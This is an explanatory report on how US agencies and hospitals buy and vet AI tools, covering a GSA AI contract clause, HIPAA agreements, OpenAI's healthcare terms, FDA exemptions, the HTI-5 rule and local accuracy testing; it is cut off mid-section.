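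*GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, raises a similar concern about the March draft, using the example of a 200-person company that sells the VA a tool for analyzing documents. Under that draft, the company would have been certifying that its AI supplier complied with every provision. The final clause requires only its best efforts in choosing and overseeing subcontractors. This is fairer to the company, but it gives the VA less assurance about the model.

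### When an update refuses less often

The seven-day notice is the duty that most directly concerns safeguards. Suppose the military hospital bought its assistant through a GSA contract, and the vendor ships an update that makes the assistant refuse less often. Doctors have complained about refusals, so they may welcome the change. The vendor has to find out whether the update removed only mistaken refusals or also some that protected people.

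As with the "minimal refusal rates" clause, counting refusals is not enough. The vendor needs at least three sets of test requests, and it needs to give each set to both the old version and the new one. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Test set | Old version | New version | Is notice due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 routine clinical questions, such as how to convert one opioid dose to another | 80 refused | 20 refused | Probably not |
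| 1,000 requests it should refuse, such as help with forging a prescription | 30 answered | 150 answered | Yes, guardrails are weaker |
| 1,000 requests for a dose that isn't in the record | 20 invented doses | 90 invented doses | Yes, answers are less truthful |

The test includes missing doses because declining to answer is sometimes correct. A vendor that trains a model to be more forthcoming can easily teach it to guess as well. If the vendor had tested only routine questions, it would have seen a clear improvement and missed any guessing.

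A fair comparison gives both versions the same requests and settings, and uses the filters that the hospital actually uses. A more permissive model may do no harm behind a filter that still blocks forged prescriptions, and a test of the model alone would miss this. The people who judge the answers should not know which version wrote them. The vendor should also repeat the requests, since a model's answers vary and a small difference may be chance.

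Deciding what counts as "material" is harder, because neither the March draft nor the final wording that Will quotes sets a threshold. An increase from 30 harmful answers to 150 is surely material, but the hospital and the vendor could disagree about an increase from 30 to 40. They could avoid this by agreeing on a figure when they place the order. A cautious vendor might also report the drop in mistaken refusals, because the clause's wider term, "behavioral constraints", could include them.

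If notice is due, the vendor must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and the negative effects it found. The seven days begin when the vendor identifies the change, so, as Zava points out, the notice need not come before the release. The vendor could finish testing on Monday, release the update on Tuesday and notify the hospital the following Monday, after doctors had unknowingly used the weaker version for six days.

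The deadline depends on the vendor identifying a harmful change, so a vendor that never runs the test may have nothing to report. This gives careless vendors an advantage over careful ones unless the government checks for itself, and the right to run assessments could help a great deal with that. The hospital can keep its own three sets of requests and run them on both versions while the old one is still available. If the vendor depends on another company for the model, that company may retire the old version on its own schedule. The vendor then has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it can.

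### Industry's objections and GSA's replies

GSA gave few direct answers to its critics. In March, GSA (2026) told vendors that it would consider their comments but issue no formal response. In October, a spokesperson said the agency was using the feedback to reduce duplicated compliance work, clarify obligations and "improve commercial workability". GSA responded more specifically through its changes to the text.

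GSA made its clearest concession on supply-chain requirements. Nvidia had argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely adopts that rule. The contractors' association PSC (2026) had welcomed the June draft's narrower license but called its flowdown duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GSA responded with a partial exemption that does not cover open-weight models. Contractors need not pass requirements about foreign ownership and control to the makers of fully open models, whose code and training data are also public, or to the makers of other open-source components.

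BSA, a software industry group, wanted GSA to exclude most companies that only provide someone else's model, arguing that they would probably be unable to comply. It also asked for a broader exception for commercial products. GSA removed "service provider" as a defined role and softened the duty to vet subcontractors. It conceded much less on commercial products, since the final clause expressly covers ordinary office software with a language model in it. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, according to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’*, but GSA went ahead with it.

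Technology companies and civil liberties groups both objected to the Unbiased AI Principles. Tillipman called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually" and greeted the removal of most of it with "Hallelujah". GSA could not drop the subject entirely while the executive order was in force, so vendors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request.

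The government also kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but told Will that she is not sure exactly what that phrase means. She worries that officials could refuse to work with a vendor over content they label ideological. For instance, an official might consider a summary of research on racial differences in pain treatment ideological, while a doctor might consider it ordinary medicine. To keep its contract, a vendor might make the model avoid the topic.

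## What does a HIPAA attestation say about a medical language model?

The federal purchasing clauses don't bind private hospitals, but HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to nearly all of them, so vendors often advertise language models as "HIPAA compliant". This usually means that the vendor will sign a business associate agreement (BAA) and has set up its service to comply with it. A hospital learns a good deal from this about who can see its patients' data, but very little about whether the model's notes are correct.

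### What the law requires of a vendor

HIPAA's Privacy Rule governs who may use and disclose patient data, and for what purposes. Its Security Rule requires safeguards for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient data.

Both rules apply to vendors that count as "business associates". Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces the definition in 45 CFR 160.103, which includes anyone outside a hospital's workforce who creates, receives, maintains or transmits patient data on its behalf for work such as data analysis, billing or quality assurance. A company whose model drafts notes from patients' visits qualifies.

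The government can fine such a vendor directly for using or disclosing data without permission. But vendors don't have to follow the whole Privacy Rule. According to the rulemaking text in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, they generally need not give patients a privacy notice or appoint a privacy official. The Security Rule lets an organization consider its size, technical capabilities, the cost of a measure and the probability of harm when it decides which measures are reasonable.

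The contract itself has to meet 45 CFR 164.504(e) and 164.314(a). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, lists ten required terms in its *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013). A BAA must:

1. state how the vendor may use and disclose patient data
2. forbid any other use or disclosure, unless the law requires it
3. require appropriate safeguards, including compliance with the Security Rule
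4. require the vendor to report unauthorized uses and disclosures, including breaches
5. require the vendor to provide data when patients ask for copies, corrections or a list of disclosures
6. hold the vendor to the Privacy Rule when it carries out one of the hospital's duties under that rule
7. open the vendor's records on its use of patient data to HHS
8. require the vendor to return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible
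9. bind subcontractors to the same restrictions
10. let the hospital end the contract if the vendor violates a material term.

None of these terms requires the vendor's output to be correct. The duty to help with corrections comes closest, since a patient can ask the hospital to fix a mistake in her record. The hospital and the vendor can agree to add other requirements, such as a maximum error rate.

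### Private certificates

The US government does not issue a HIPAA certificate. HHS's *Are we required to “certify” our organization’s compliance with the standards* explains that the Security Rule does not require certification and that the department does not recognize private certificates. HHS can still find a violation at an organization that has one. The rule does require organizations to evaluate their security periodically, which they may do themselves or pay an outside firm to do (45 CFR 164.308(a)(8)).

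"HIPAA compliant" is a vendor's own claim. A signed business associate agreement (BAA) supports the claim because the vendor is liable for breaking its terms, and the vendor may also have paid for a private audit. The compliance company Medcurity writes in *Is There a HIPAA Certification?* that large healthcare customers commonly require a SOC 2 Type II audit, and that business partners often accept a HITRUST certificate as evidence of compliance.

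In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm examines whether a vendor's controls worked over a period of months. Each vendor describes its own controls, so the number varies, and the auditor judges them against general criteria. Every audit covers security, and the vendor can add other categories, such as processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately.

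The vendor decides whether the audit includes processing integrity, the category that might seem to cover a model's medical notes. The vendor also largely defines what accurate processing means for its product, so an auditor could confirm that every recorded visit produced one note in the right patient's file without comparing any note with its recording.

HITRUST, a private standards organization, prescribes the controls itself and maps them to HIPAA's requirements. It also offers a security certification for AI systems. Such audits are valuable to a hospital that cannot inspect a vendor's servers itself, because they can provide good evidence that outsiders cannot easily steal data or tamper with a model.

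### What OpenAI changes for healthcare customers

OpenAI's published terms show what a vendor builds, limits or switches off to sign a business associate agreement (BAA). OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), posted in July, is part of the BAA, and OpenAI can revise it.

The guide deals at length with how long OpenAI keeps data. A hospital whose own software sends patient data to OpenAI's models currently needs one of four special settings:

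| Setting | What happens to requests and answers |
|---|---|
| Zero Data Retention | OpenAI does not keep them or log them for human review, as long as the hospital uses eligible functions |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | OpenAI does not log them for misuse checks or human review, though the hospital may store them in the service |
| Safety Retention | The same, unless an automated classifier flags a possible violation of OpenAI's rules or the law requires logging |
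| Eyes Off | OpenAI keeps them in its misuse logs, but no person may read them unless the law requires it |

The March 2026 edition of OpenAI's guide offered only the first two settings. The company has since added two that let it keep more. The guide gives no reason, but a company that keeps nothing will have trouble investigating a user who seems to want help with a poisoning. A privacy safeguard can therefore weaken a safeguard against misuse. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by screening requests automatically and keeping only the results, such as the type of violation and a confidence score. If these show persistent violations, it may suspend the hospital's access.

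Different terms apply to staff who use ChatGPT directly. OpenAI keeps their conversations for as long as the contract lasts, unless a user deletes them or the hospital chooses a shorter period.

In its *Business Terms*, OpenAI also promises not to use customers' content to develop or improve its services. This promise does not stop a hospital from training a model for itself. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) among the functions that may process patient data.

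For access control, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* lists role-based permissions, audit logs and customer-managed encryption keys. The July guide makes the hospital responsible for setting up single sign-on, monitoring its staff's use and backing up data. The hospital should also encrypt its computers and phones, because the app may store unfinished messages on them.

The most visible change to the product is in how it handles restricted features. For ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces, the March guide barred patient data from the memory feature, agent mode and the coding tool Codex, because OpenAI had not evaluated them for HIPAA compliance. It recommended that hospitals turn these features off and made those that didn't solely liable for any HIPAA breach. The July guide instead covers preconfigured healthcare and regulated versions. Features outside the BAA are now off by default,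 but an administrator can turn them on for work without patient data.

OpenAI also changed web search. The March guide warned that searches could send patient data to outside search companies. In eligible workspaces, the model now searches OpenAI's own index of the web, so those companies don't receive a patient's name even if a doctor types it into a search.

Hospitals need to check the list of covered features regularly. The July guide excluded the cloud version of Codex, but OpenAI's feature list now includes it. The BAA still does not cover "improved memory", which draws on a user's past chats.

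### Who answers for accuracy

OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum*, in a version apparently from November 2024, requires customers to test the service for accuracy in their own use cases and to ensure that only qualified people use it for healthcare work. OpenAI disclaims responsibility for any diagnosis or course of treatment, and caps its total liability under the addendum at $1 million or three times the customer's annual payments, whichever is greater.

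OpenAI may have changed these details since, but its general terms still make customers solely responsible for evaluating the output. In its *Service Terms*, OpenAI tells users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify the information it gives and not to use the product to analyze medical images. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes similar terms for OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer health services in *Health Care Without the Hospital*. Both companies disclaim liability for the accuracy of health-related answers.

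A vendor can reasonably argue for such terms. A general-purpose model might summarize cancer records at one hospital and draft letters to insurers at another, and OpenAI cannot test every use in advance. Doctors also have training and legal duties that a software company lacks. But the hospital usually cannot see how OpenAI trained the model or change how it behaves, so the terms make the hospital responsible for finding mistakes that only the vendor can fix at their source.

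### The delayed Security Rule revision

HHS proposed a much stricter Security Rule in January 2025. The proposal, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (Federal Register, 2025), reports that HHS investigators found many organizations might not be documenting their security measures. The current rule has some "addressable" requirements, which an organization can meet with a reasonable alternative or skip if it documents why they don't suit its circumstances. The proposal would end this category and make nearly every requirement mandatory.

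The proposed rule would also set firm deadlines. A hospital would have to cut off a departing employee's access within an hour, and a vendor would have to tell its customers within 24 hours of activating its emergency plan. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) lists other requirements, including yearly penetration tests and vulnerability scans every six months. Hospitals would also have to obtain written verification at least once a year that their vendors use certain technical safeguards. This would give hospitals more current evidence than a BAA signed years ago.

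The proposal would also require hospitals to inventory AI software that handles patient data and use that inventory in their risk analysis, according to FBT Gibbons' *Proposed HIPAA Security Rule Requires AI Governance*. JD Supra's *AI Meets HIPAA Security* adds that, in HHS's view, the Security Rule covers patient data in AI training sets. Physicians Practice's *Key Components of the HHS Security Rule NPRM* says the two main concerns about AI are that it could mine sensitive data and that criminals could use it for more sophisticated attacks. Neither concern covers a model that misreports what a patient said.

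The revision is unlikely to take effect soon. The government's regulatory agenda previously projected final action for May 2026, but the 2026 edition lists the revision as a "long-term action" and projects July 2027. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* confirms that the current rule remains in effect until then.

The delay gives critics more time to seek changes. The EHR Association, the trade group for makers of electronic health records, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that some requirements are too vague. The proposal calls for encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" but doesn't name any, so organizations would have to guess what counts. The group accepts that HHS wants a rule that won't become outdated, but replies that HHS already names specific NIST publications in its guidance on data breaches. The group's members have an interest in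 predictable rules, but the criticism is sound. Without a named standard, a hospital would struggle to check even a vendor's encryption, which is normally among the easiest safeguards to confirm.

### An AI scribe that invents an allergy

Suppose a hospital buys an AI scribe, a program that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the doctor's note. The vendor has signed a BAA. It encrypts all patient data, never trains on it, and deletes each recording after a day. Its SOC 2 report is clean.

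During a visit, a patient mentions that her sister is allergic to penicillin. The scribe writes that the patient is allergic. The doctor signs the note at the end of a long day, and the false allergy enters her record. A year later she comes back with a serious infection. Another doctor sees the allergy and chooses a drug that works less well than penicillin.

An auditor who checked the main duties under HIPAA and the BAA would probably find nothing wrong:

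| Duty | What the auditor would find |
|---|---|
| Use data only as agreed | The vendor used the recording to write a note, as the BAA allows |
| Prevent unauthorized access | Only staff who were treating the patient opened her record |
| Protect stored data | The vendor encrypted the note, including the false allergy |
| Keep activity logs | The log correctly shows that the scribe wrote the draft and the doctor signed it |
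| Report breaches | Nobody disclosed data improperly, so the vendor has nothing to report |
| Back up data | The backup is an exact copy of the record, mistake included |
| Correct the record on request | The patient has not asked for a correction |

The proposed Security Rule would do little to change this. It would require a hospital to verify that it has copied data accurately to its backups, but an accurate copy of a false note would meet that requirement.

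Of these duties, only the duty to consider a patient's request for a correction directly concerns whether a record is true. Under 45 CFR 164.526, a patient can ask the hospital to amend her record, and one valid ground for refusing is that the record is already accurate and complete. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and many patients may never read their notes. A separate change to the Privacy Rule, which GAO reviewed in December 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027, is partly meant to make it easier for patients to access their data. It could help more of them find mistakes.

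Even then, the correction would do little to improve the scribe. OpenAI's addendum says the company does not maintain the official records that hospitals use to make decisions about patients. If OpenAI receives a correction request, it only has to forward the request to the customer. The hospital would fix one patient's allergy list, but the model could make the same mistake with the next patient.

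### Could the rule on data integrity apply?

The Security Rule's duty to protect integrity is the most plausible basis for a broader requirement. 45 CFR 164.304 defines integrity in the usual security sense, meaning that nobody has altered or destroyed information without authorization. The technical standard in 164.312(c) requires organizations to protect electronic patient data from "improper alteration or destruction".

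A lawyer could argue that an invented allergy is an improper alteration. If the record listed "no known drug allergies" before the visit and the scribe's note led to a change in that entry, the software made a correct record false. The word "improper" does not obviously limit the rule to changes made by hackers. Hospitals must also analyze risks to the integrity of their data, and they can hardly claim they did not foresee mistakes when the vendor tells them in its terms to verify every answer.

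The opposing argument is stronger here. The definition depends on authorization. The hospital authorized the scribe to draft notes, and the doctor approved this one. A scribe also mostly writes new text rather than altering old entries. If every false statement in a record were an integrity failure, a nurse who recorded a misheard dose would also have caused a security violation, which HHS probably did not intend.

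The integrity rule would fit better if the software could change records on its own. Suppose the hospital lets an AI agent suggest updates to allergy lists, but a faulty setting allows the agent to make them directly. If the agent adds a false allergy, it has altered the record without authorization, and the hospital's access controls should have stopped it. But the violation would be the unauthorized change, so adding a real allergy would have been a violation too.

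Even under a broad reading of integrity, the Security Rule requires reasonable measures and sets no maximum rate for errors such as invented allergies. A hospital might therefore comply by adopting a written policy that doctors must check every note, even if they don't have time to do it. HHS could help by stating in guidance that risk analyses must cover facts invented by AI systems.

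## How do hospitals decide that an AI tool is safe enough to buy?

A private hospital mostly has to judge for itself how often an AI scribe invents an allergy, because a signed business associate agreement (BAA) and a clean security audit don't measure that. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review many of the AI tools that hospitals buy. A rule that makes vendors of health record software disclose facts about their predictive models ends on December 28, 2026. Accreditors have begun to examine how hospitals manage AI, but a hospital usually has to run its own test to learn how a tool performs on its patients.

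Many doctors already use AI while hospitals are still working out how to decide which tools are safe enough to buy. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey that found 81% of physicians use AI.

### From questionnaire to contract

Hospitals differ, but a purchase often involves a security questionnaire, a governance committee, a pilot and a contract negotiation.

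The questionnaire comes from the hospital's security staff, who ask where the vendor stores patient data, how it encrypts the data, which subcontractors can see it, and whether the vendor has ever had a breach. A vendor can answer most of this from its audit reports, and the hospital can reject a weak answer before any doctor has tried the product. Security staff may also ask about accuracy, but they are poorly placed to judge the reply.

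That job belongs to the governance committee, where doctors, nurses, IT staff and lawyers decide what the tool is for and who is accountable for it. Federal safety guides from 2025 recommend including experts such as data scientists, and call for "real-world testing and monitoring with local data", as quoted in VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Three-quarters of hospitals reported that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the federal health technology office now called ONC. Several groups may catch more problems than one, but each can assume that another has run the test.

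In a pilot, a few doctors use the tool for some weeks. If the hospital measures only how many minutes they save and how much they like the tool, a scribe that records a sister's penicillin allergy as the patient's own could do very well. To find that mistake, someone other than the doctor who signed the note has to compare the note with the recording of the visit. This check can conflict with privacy. If the vendor deletes every recording after a day, there is almost no time to do the check, so the hospital would need patients' permission to keep some recordings longer.

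The contract then determines what happens after the pilot. These invented examples show how far the wording can differ:

| Subject | Wording that favors the vendor | Wording that favors the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The vendor makes reasonable efforts to produce accurate notes | No more than two invented facts per 1,000 notes, under a counting method that both sides accept |
| Updates | The vendor may change the model at any time | The vendor gives 30 days' notice, and the hospital may test the new version first |
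| Monitoring | The hospital must check all output | The vendor stores each draft beside the signed note, so that the hospital can count corrections |
| Liability | The vendor pays no more than one year's fees | The vendor also pays for harm if the error rate exceeds the limit |

A vendor has reason to resist the third column because its scribe may work well in a quiet office and badly in a crowded emergency room, and the vendor controls neither setting. The two sides could agree on a limit for each setting, but that requires more testing, and the hospital needs enough bargaining power to insist on it.

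Hospitals can easily count how often doctors correct an AI tool, but the count misses every mistake that the doctor also missed. One example of such records comes from Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. These were not necessarily all AI errors, since the software may be designed to leave doubtful cases to people. In the first three months, Medicare also sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The public learned of these demands only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for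 the records.

### What the FDA reviews

The FDA regulates medical devices, and some software counts as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision-support software from that category. To qualify, a program must meet four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), Covington (2026) and the training provider CITI Program describe roughly as follows:

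1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as those from a laboratory test.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or trusted clinical references.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without driving it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend anyone to rely mainly on the software.

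A program that looks for tumors on X-rays fails the first criterion, so it remains a device. An app that gives treatment advice directly to patients generally remains one too, because the exemption is for software that professionals use. A program that suggests an antibiotic to a doctor would probably be exempt if it also displayed the laboratory results and the guideline behind the suggestion, but probably not if it displayed only the name of the drug. An AI scribe that only writes up what people said makes no recommendation, so it may well be outside the FDA's review too.

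The fourth criterion gives vendors a reason to build a useful safeguard, because a doctor who can see the evidence for a suggestion can catch a bad one. But the exemption depends on whether the maker intends doctors to be able to check the evidence, and a tired doctor may accept a suggestion without checking. A language model can also write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 interpretation of these criteria with a new version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to Covington, critics of the old version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions the law did not contain. The FDA's commissioner said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that the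 new version does not specifically mention AI. They also found it unusual that the FDA made more than minor changes without asking for public comment. Cooley considers the changes incremental.

The FDA's approach to devices that use generative AI is still developing. In October 2026 the American Hospital Association sent the agency recommendations on "potential regulatory frameworks" for them, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). General-purpose chatbots are harder for the FDA to regulate, because whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. For example, a chatbot sold for office work does not become a medical device just because a nurse asks it about a rash.

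### The end of the model card rule

Hospitals have also had access to information about AI tools inside the health record through ONC's certification program for health record software. Vendors join voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. Since January 2025, vendors whose certified software offers a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), have had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. These include who built and funded it, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the vendor will maintain it. California Attorney General (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label.

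The rule required disclosure and risk management but set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor that truthfully reported a poor result could still comply. It covered predictive tools, so a scribe that only drafts notes may never have needed a card.

ONC released its HTI-5 rule, which removes both duties, on October 26, 2026, and the rule takes effect on December 28, as GAO confirms. The proposal would have deleted 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule deletes only 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still removes the model card requirement. Certification audits also no longer check how vendors monitor for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or medical practice change. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists drift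 monitoring among the risk-management duties that the rule removes.

ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the proposal had already cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues more generally that a lighter program will leave developers more time for their customers' needs and give hospitals more products to choose from. ONC expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, though the model card accounts for only part of that.

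Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed removing the card. Some argued that its real readers were the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. This is a good reply to ONC's first reason for removing it. Doctors ignoring the card is a reason to take it off their screens, but a committee choosing between two sepsis alerts may still need it. ONC's reliance on the FDA is also weak, because many decision-support tools inside the record qualify for the exemption from device review.

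Still, a committee can file a card without reading it, just as a doctor can ignore one. Evidence that committees had rejected or corrected tools because of the card would strengthen the case for it. The main national surveys of hospitals' testing cannot provide this evidence because they cover 2023 and 2024, before the rule applied.

Hospitals can still ask for the same facts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write all 31 into the purchase contract and require them again with every update. Contract terms might work better than the federal card, because the hospital could refuse to pay if the vendor left out the test results. But each hospital now has to negotiate for information that vendors previously had to give everyone.

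### What accreditors examine

Private organizations have started to offer their own approval. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance in September 2025 with seven elements of responsible AI use. VA OIG lists them. The table sets out what a hospital could show for each, first on paper and then in practice:

| Element | Evidence on paper | Evidence that it works |
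|---|---|---|
| Formal governance | The committee's charter and minutes | A tool that the committee rejected or changed |
| Patient privacy and transparency | A notice to patients | Patients who know that AI drafted their notes |
| Data security and use protections | Policies and audit reports | Results of attempted break-ins |
| Ongoing quality monitoring | A monitoring plan | Monthly error rates |
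| Voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events | A reporting form | Actual reports, and corrections that followed |
| Risk and bias assessments | A completed form | Test results for different groups of patients |
| Staff education and training | Attendance records | Doctors who catch mistakes planted in a draft |

An accreditor that accepted only the paper evidence in the middle column would learn whether a hospital was organized, but not whether the scribe was accurate. That evidence still has some value, because a hospital without a committee or a monitoring plan is unlikely to run the test at all.

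The Joint Commission has since created a certification. Its leaders want it to suit both major health systems and small rural clinics, and everything in between (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). This makes the certification more widely useful, but it probably limits how much local testing the Joint Commission can demand. Hackensack Meridian Health, a large New Jersey network, was the first to earn it, in August 2026. Its medical informatics chief said the network had been refining its AI governance for years (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*).

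URAC, another healthcare accreditor, awarded its first AI accreditations the same month, to the companies Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) describes the program as a national standard for responsible AI governance. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026), an account from inside the process, presents it as a way to ensure trustworthy governance in care and decisions. A participant knows what the reviewers asked for, but an organization that has gone through accreditation also has reason to praise it.

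The American College of Radiology announced a narrower program in December 2026. It will evaluate how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, beginning with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026). A program for one specialty could demand stronger evidence than a general one. For example, an accreditor could ask to see a radiology department's comparison of what the software marked on scans with the eventual diagnoses.

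The first URAC and Joint Commission awards are only four months old, so it is too early to know whether accredited organizations make fewer AI-related mistakes. Better reporting might eventually help answer that. ECRI, a patient safety organization, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

### How many hospitals test locally

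The best-known figures come from a 2025 study in *Health Affairs* by Nong and colleagues, who analyzed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 annual survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, most often to predict how inpatients would fare, identify high-risk outpatients and help with scheduling, according to the University of Minnesota. Of the hospitals that used models, 79% had at least some from the company that made their health record software.

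The researchers then asked whether hospitals had evaluated their models locally, meaning on data from their own health system. Among hospitals that used models, 61% had done this for accuracy and 44% for bias. In a group of 1,000 hospitals with the same pattern, 650 would use predictive models, and about 250 of those would not have reported a local test of accuracy.

In a newer federal survey, ASTP found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Most of these hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after installation, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. A hospital could therefore count as testing its AI even if it had tested only a sepsis alert and none of its nine other tools.

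Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, and "evaluated for accuracy" could describe a careful study of thousands of patients or a quick check of a few records. The surveys cover predictive models, which are in one way easier to test than language models. A hospital can score a sepsis prediction by waiting to see whether the patient develops sepsis, but scoring an AI scribe's note requires a person to compare it with what happened during the visit.

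### Two chat tools at the VA

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs one of the country's largest health systems, so it has enough patients to test AI tools on and enough bargaining power with vendors. It authorized two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for use with patient information. A doctor can paste in part of a record, ask for a summary or a draft note, and copy the answer into the patient's file.

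In January 2026, the VA inspector general's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned of a potential risk to patients. Two small teams, one with three people, informally led the work on generative AI. They had not coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the tools for clinical use. VA also had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

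The final report, published in June, explains how this could happen. A 2025 White House memo requires agencies to identify "high-impact" uses of AI and manage their risks. VA put its AI scribe in that category, so it had to test the scribe before deployment and provide human oversight. VA left out the two chat tools, although staff used them for much the same work. Of 135 prompts staff had shared in an internal library, 79 were clinical, and the sample the inspectors examined mostly concerned drafting notes and summarizing care. VA did not centrally evaluate these prompts or the answers they produced.

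VA's leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasized that users were responsible for checking the output. The comparison has some merit, since nobody can test every question that staff might ask a general-purpose tool. The White House had also told agencies to reduce unnecessary barriers to AI. But unlike a search engine, which directs a doctor to existing pages, a chat tool writes new text about her patient. VA could also have tested the two most common clinical tasks, even though it couldn't test every question.

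Staff also could not label or trace AI-generated text in the record. The inspector general warned of a potential risk, not a known injury, but without labels VA would have trouble finding an injury if one occurred. If ten patients had false allergies in their notes, investigators could not readily tell whether the same tool had written all ten entries.

VA OIG recommended that VA address the use and oversight of the chat tools, evaluate them as high-impact AI that requires safeguards, and include AI risks in its existing patient safety programs. VA's under secretary for health agreed in principle with the first recommendation and fully with the other two. VA is developing guidance and quality checks for clinical use of the tools. It has also begun working with the Defense Health Agency, which runs military hospitals, so that staff can report AI-related events through their patient safety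 reporting system.

### Large hospitals and small ones

Resources seem to help hospitals test AI models, though VA's case shows that size does not guarantee testing. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to test models locally. Healthcare Dive quotes their concern about a "growing digital divide". Hospitals that built their own models also reported more testing than those that used a vendor's, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This is unsurprising, since a hospital that can build a model already has people who know how to test one.

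A large academic hospital might have its data scientists run a sepsis alert silently for three months, compare its warnings with patients' outcomes, and tell the vendor to adjust it before any nurse sees an alarm. The AHA's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends standard measures, consistent documentation and central governance, which suit such a hospital. A rural hospital with 25 beds may have one or two people to look after all its software, so it will probably switch on whatever its record vendor provides and trust the vendor's figures.

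Those figures can be useful because a vendor with hundreds of customers can test an alert on far more patients than a 25-bed hospital treats in a decade, and a small local test could easily miss a rare failure. But good average results may hide poor ones at hospitals where patients are older or laboratory results take longer to arrive, so a small hospital needs results from similar hospitals. The model card was supposed to help by disclosing which patients the tool was intended for and how the vendor had validated it. Small hospitals have the least power to get the same information by contract.

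ASTP found that small, rural and independent hospitals use less predictive AI than others, which for now limits how many patients a bad model can affect there. As these hospitals buy more AI, they could share the work of testing it. One hospital in a region could test an AI scribe and give its neighbors the results, if its vendor contract allows it.

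## How much can an acceptance test show?

A hospital that tests an AI scribe, or relies on another hospital's results, has to decide what a pass proves. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (an eval is a test of a model). A pass can support a claim about how often the system fails, but only for the version, users and kinds of cases tested. To claim a lower failure rate, the buyer needs a test with more cases.

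### The rule of three

Suppose the military hospital's assistant summarizes 300 test records and never invents a drug dose. If it invented a dose in 1% of records, each summary would have a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance of 300 clean summaries in a row would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. The result would therefore be surprising if the assistant's true rate were 1% or more, but it doesn't show that the assistant will never invent a dose.

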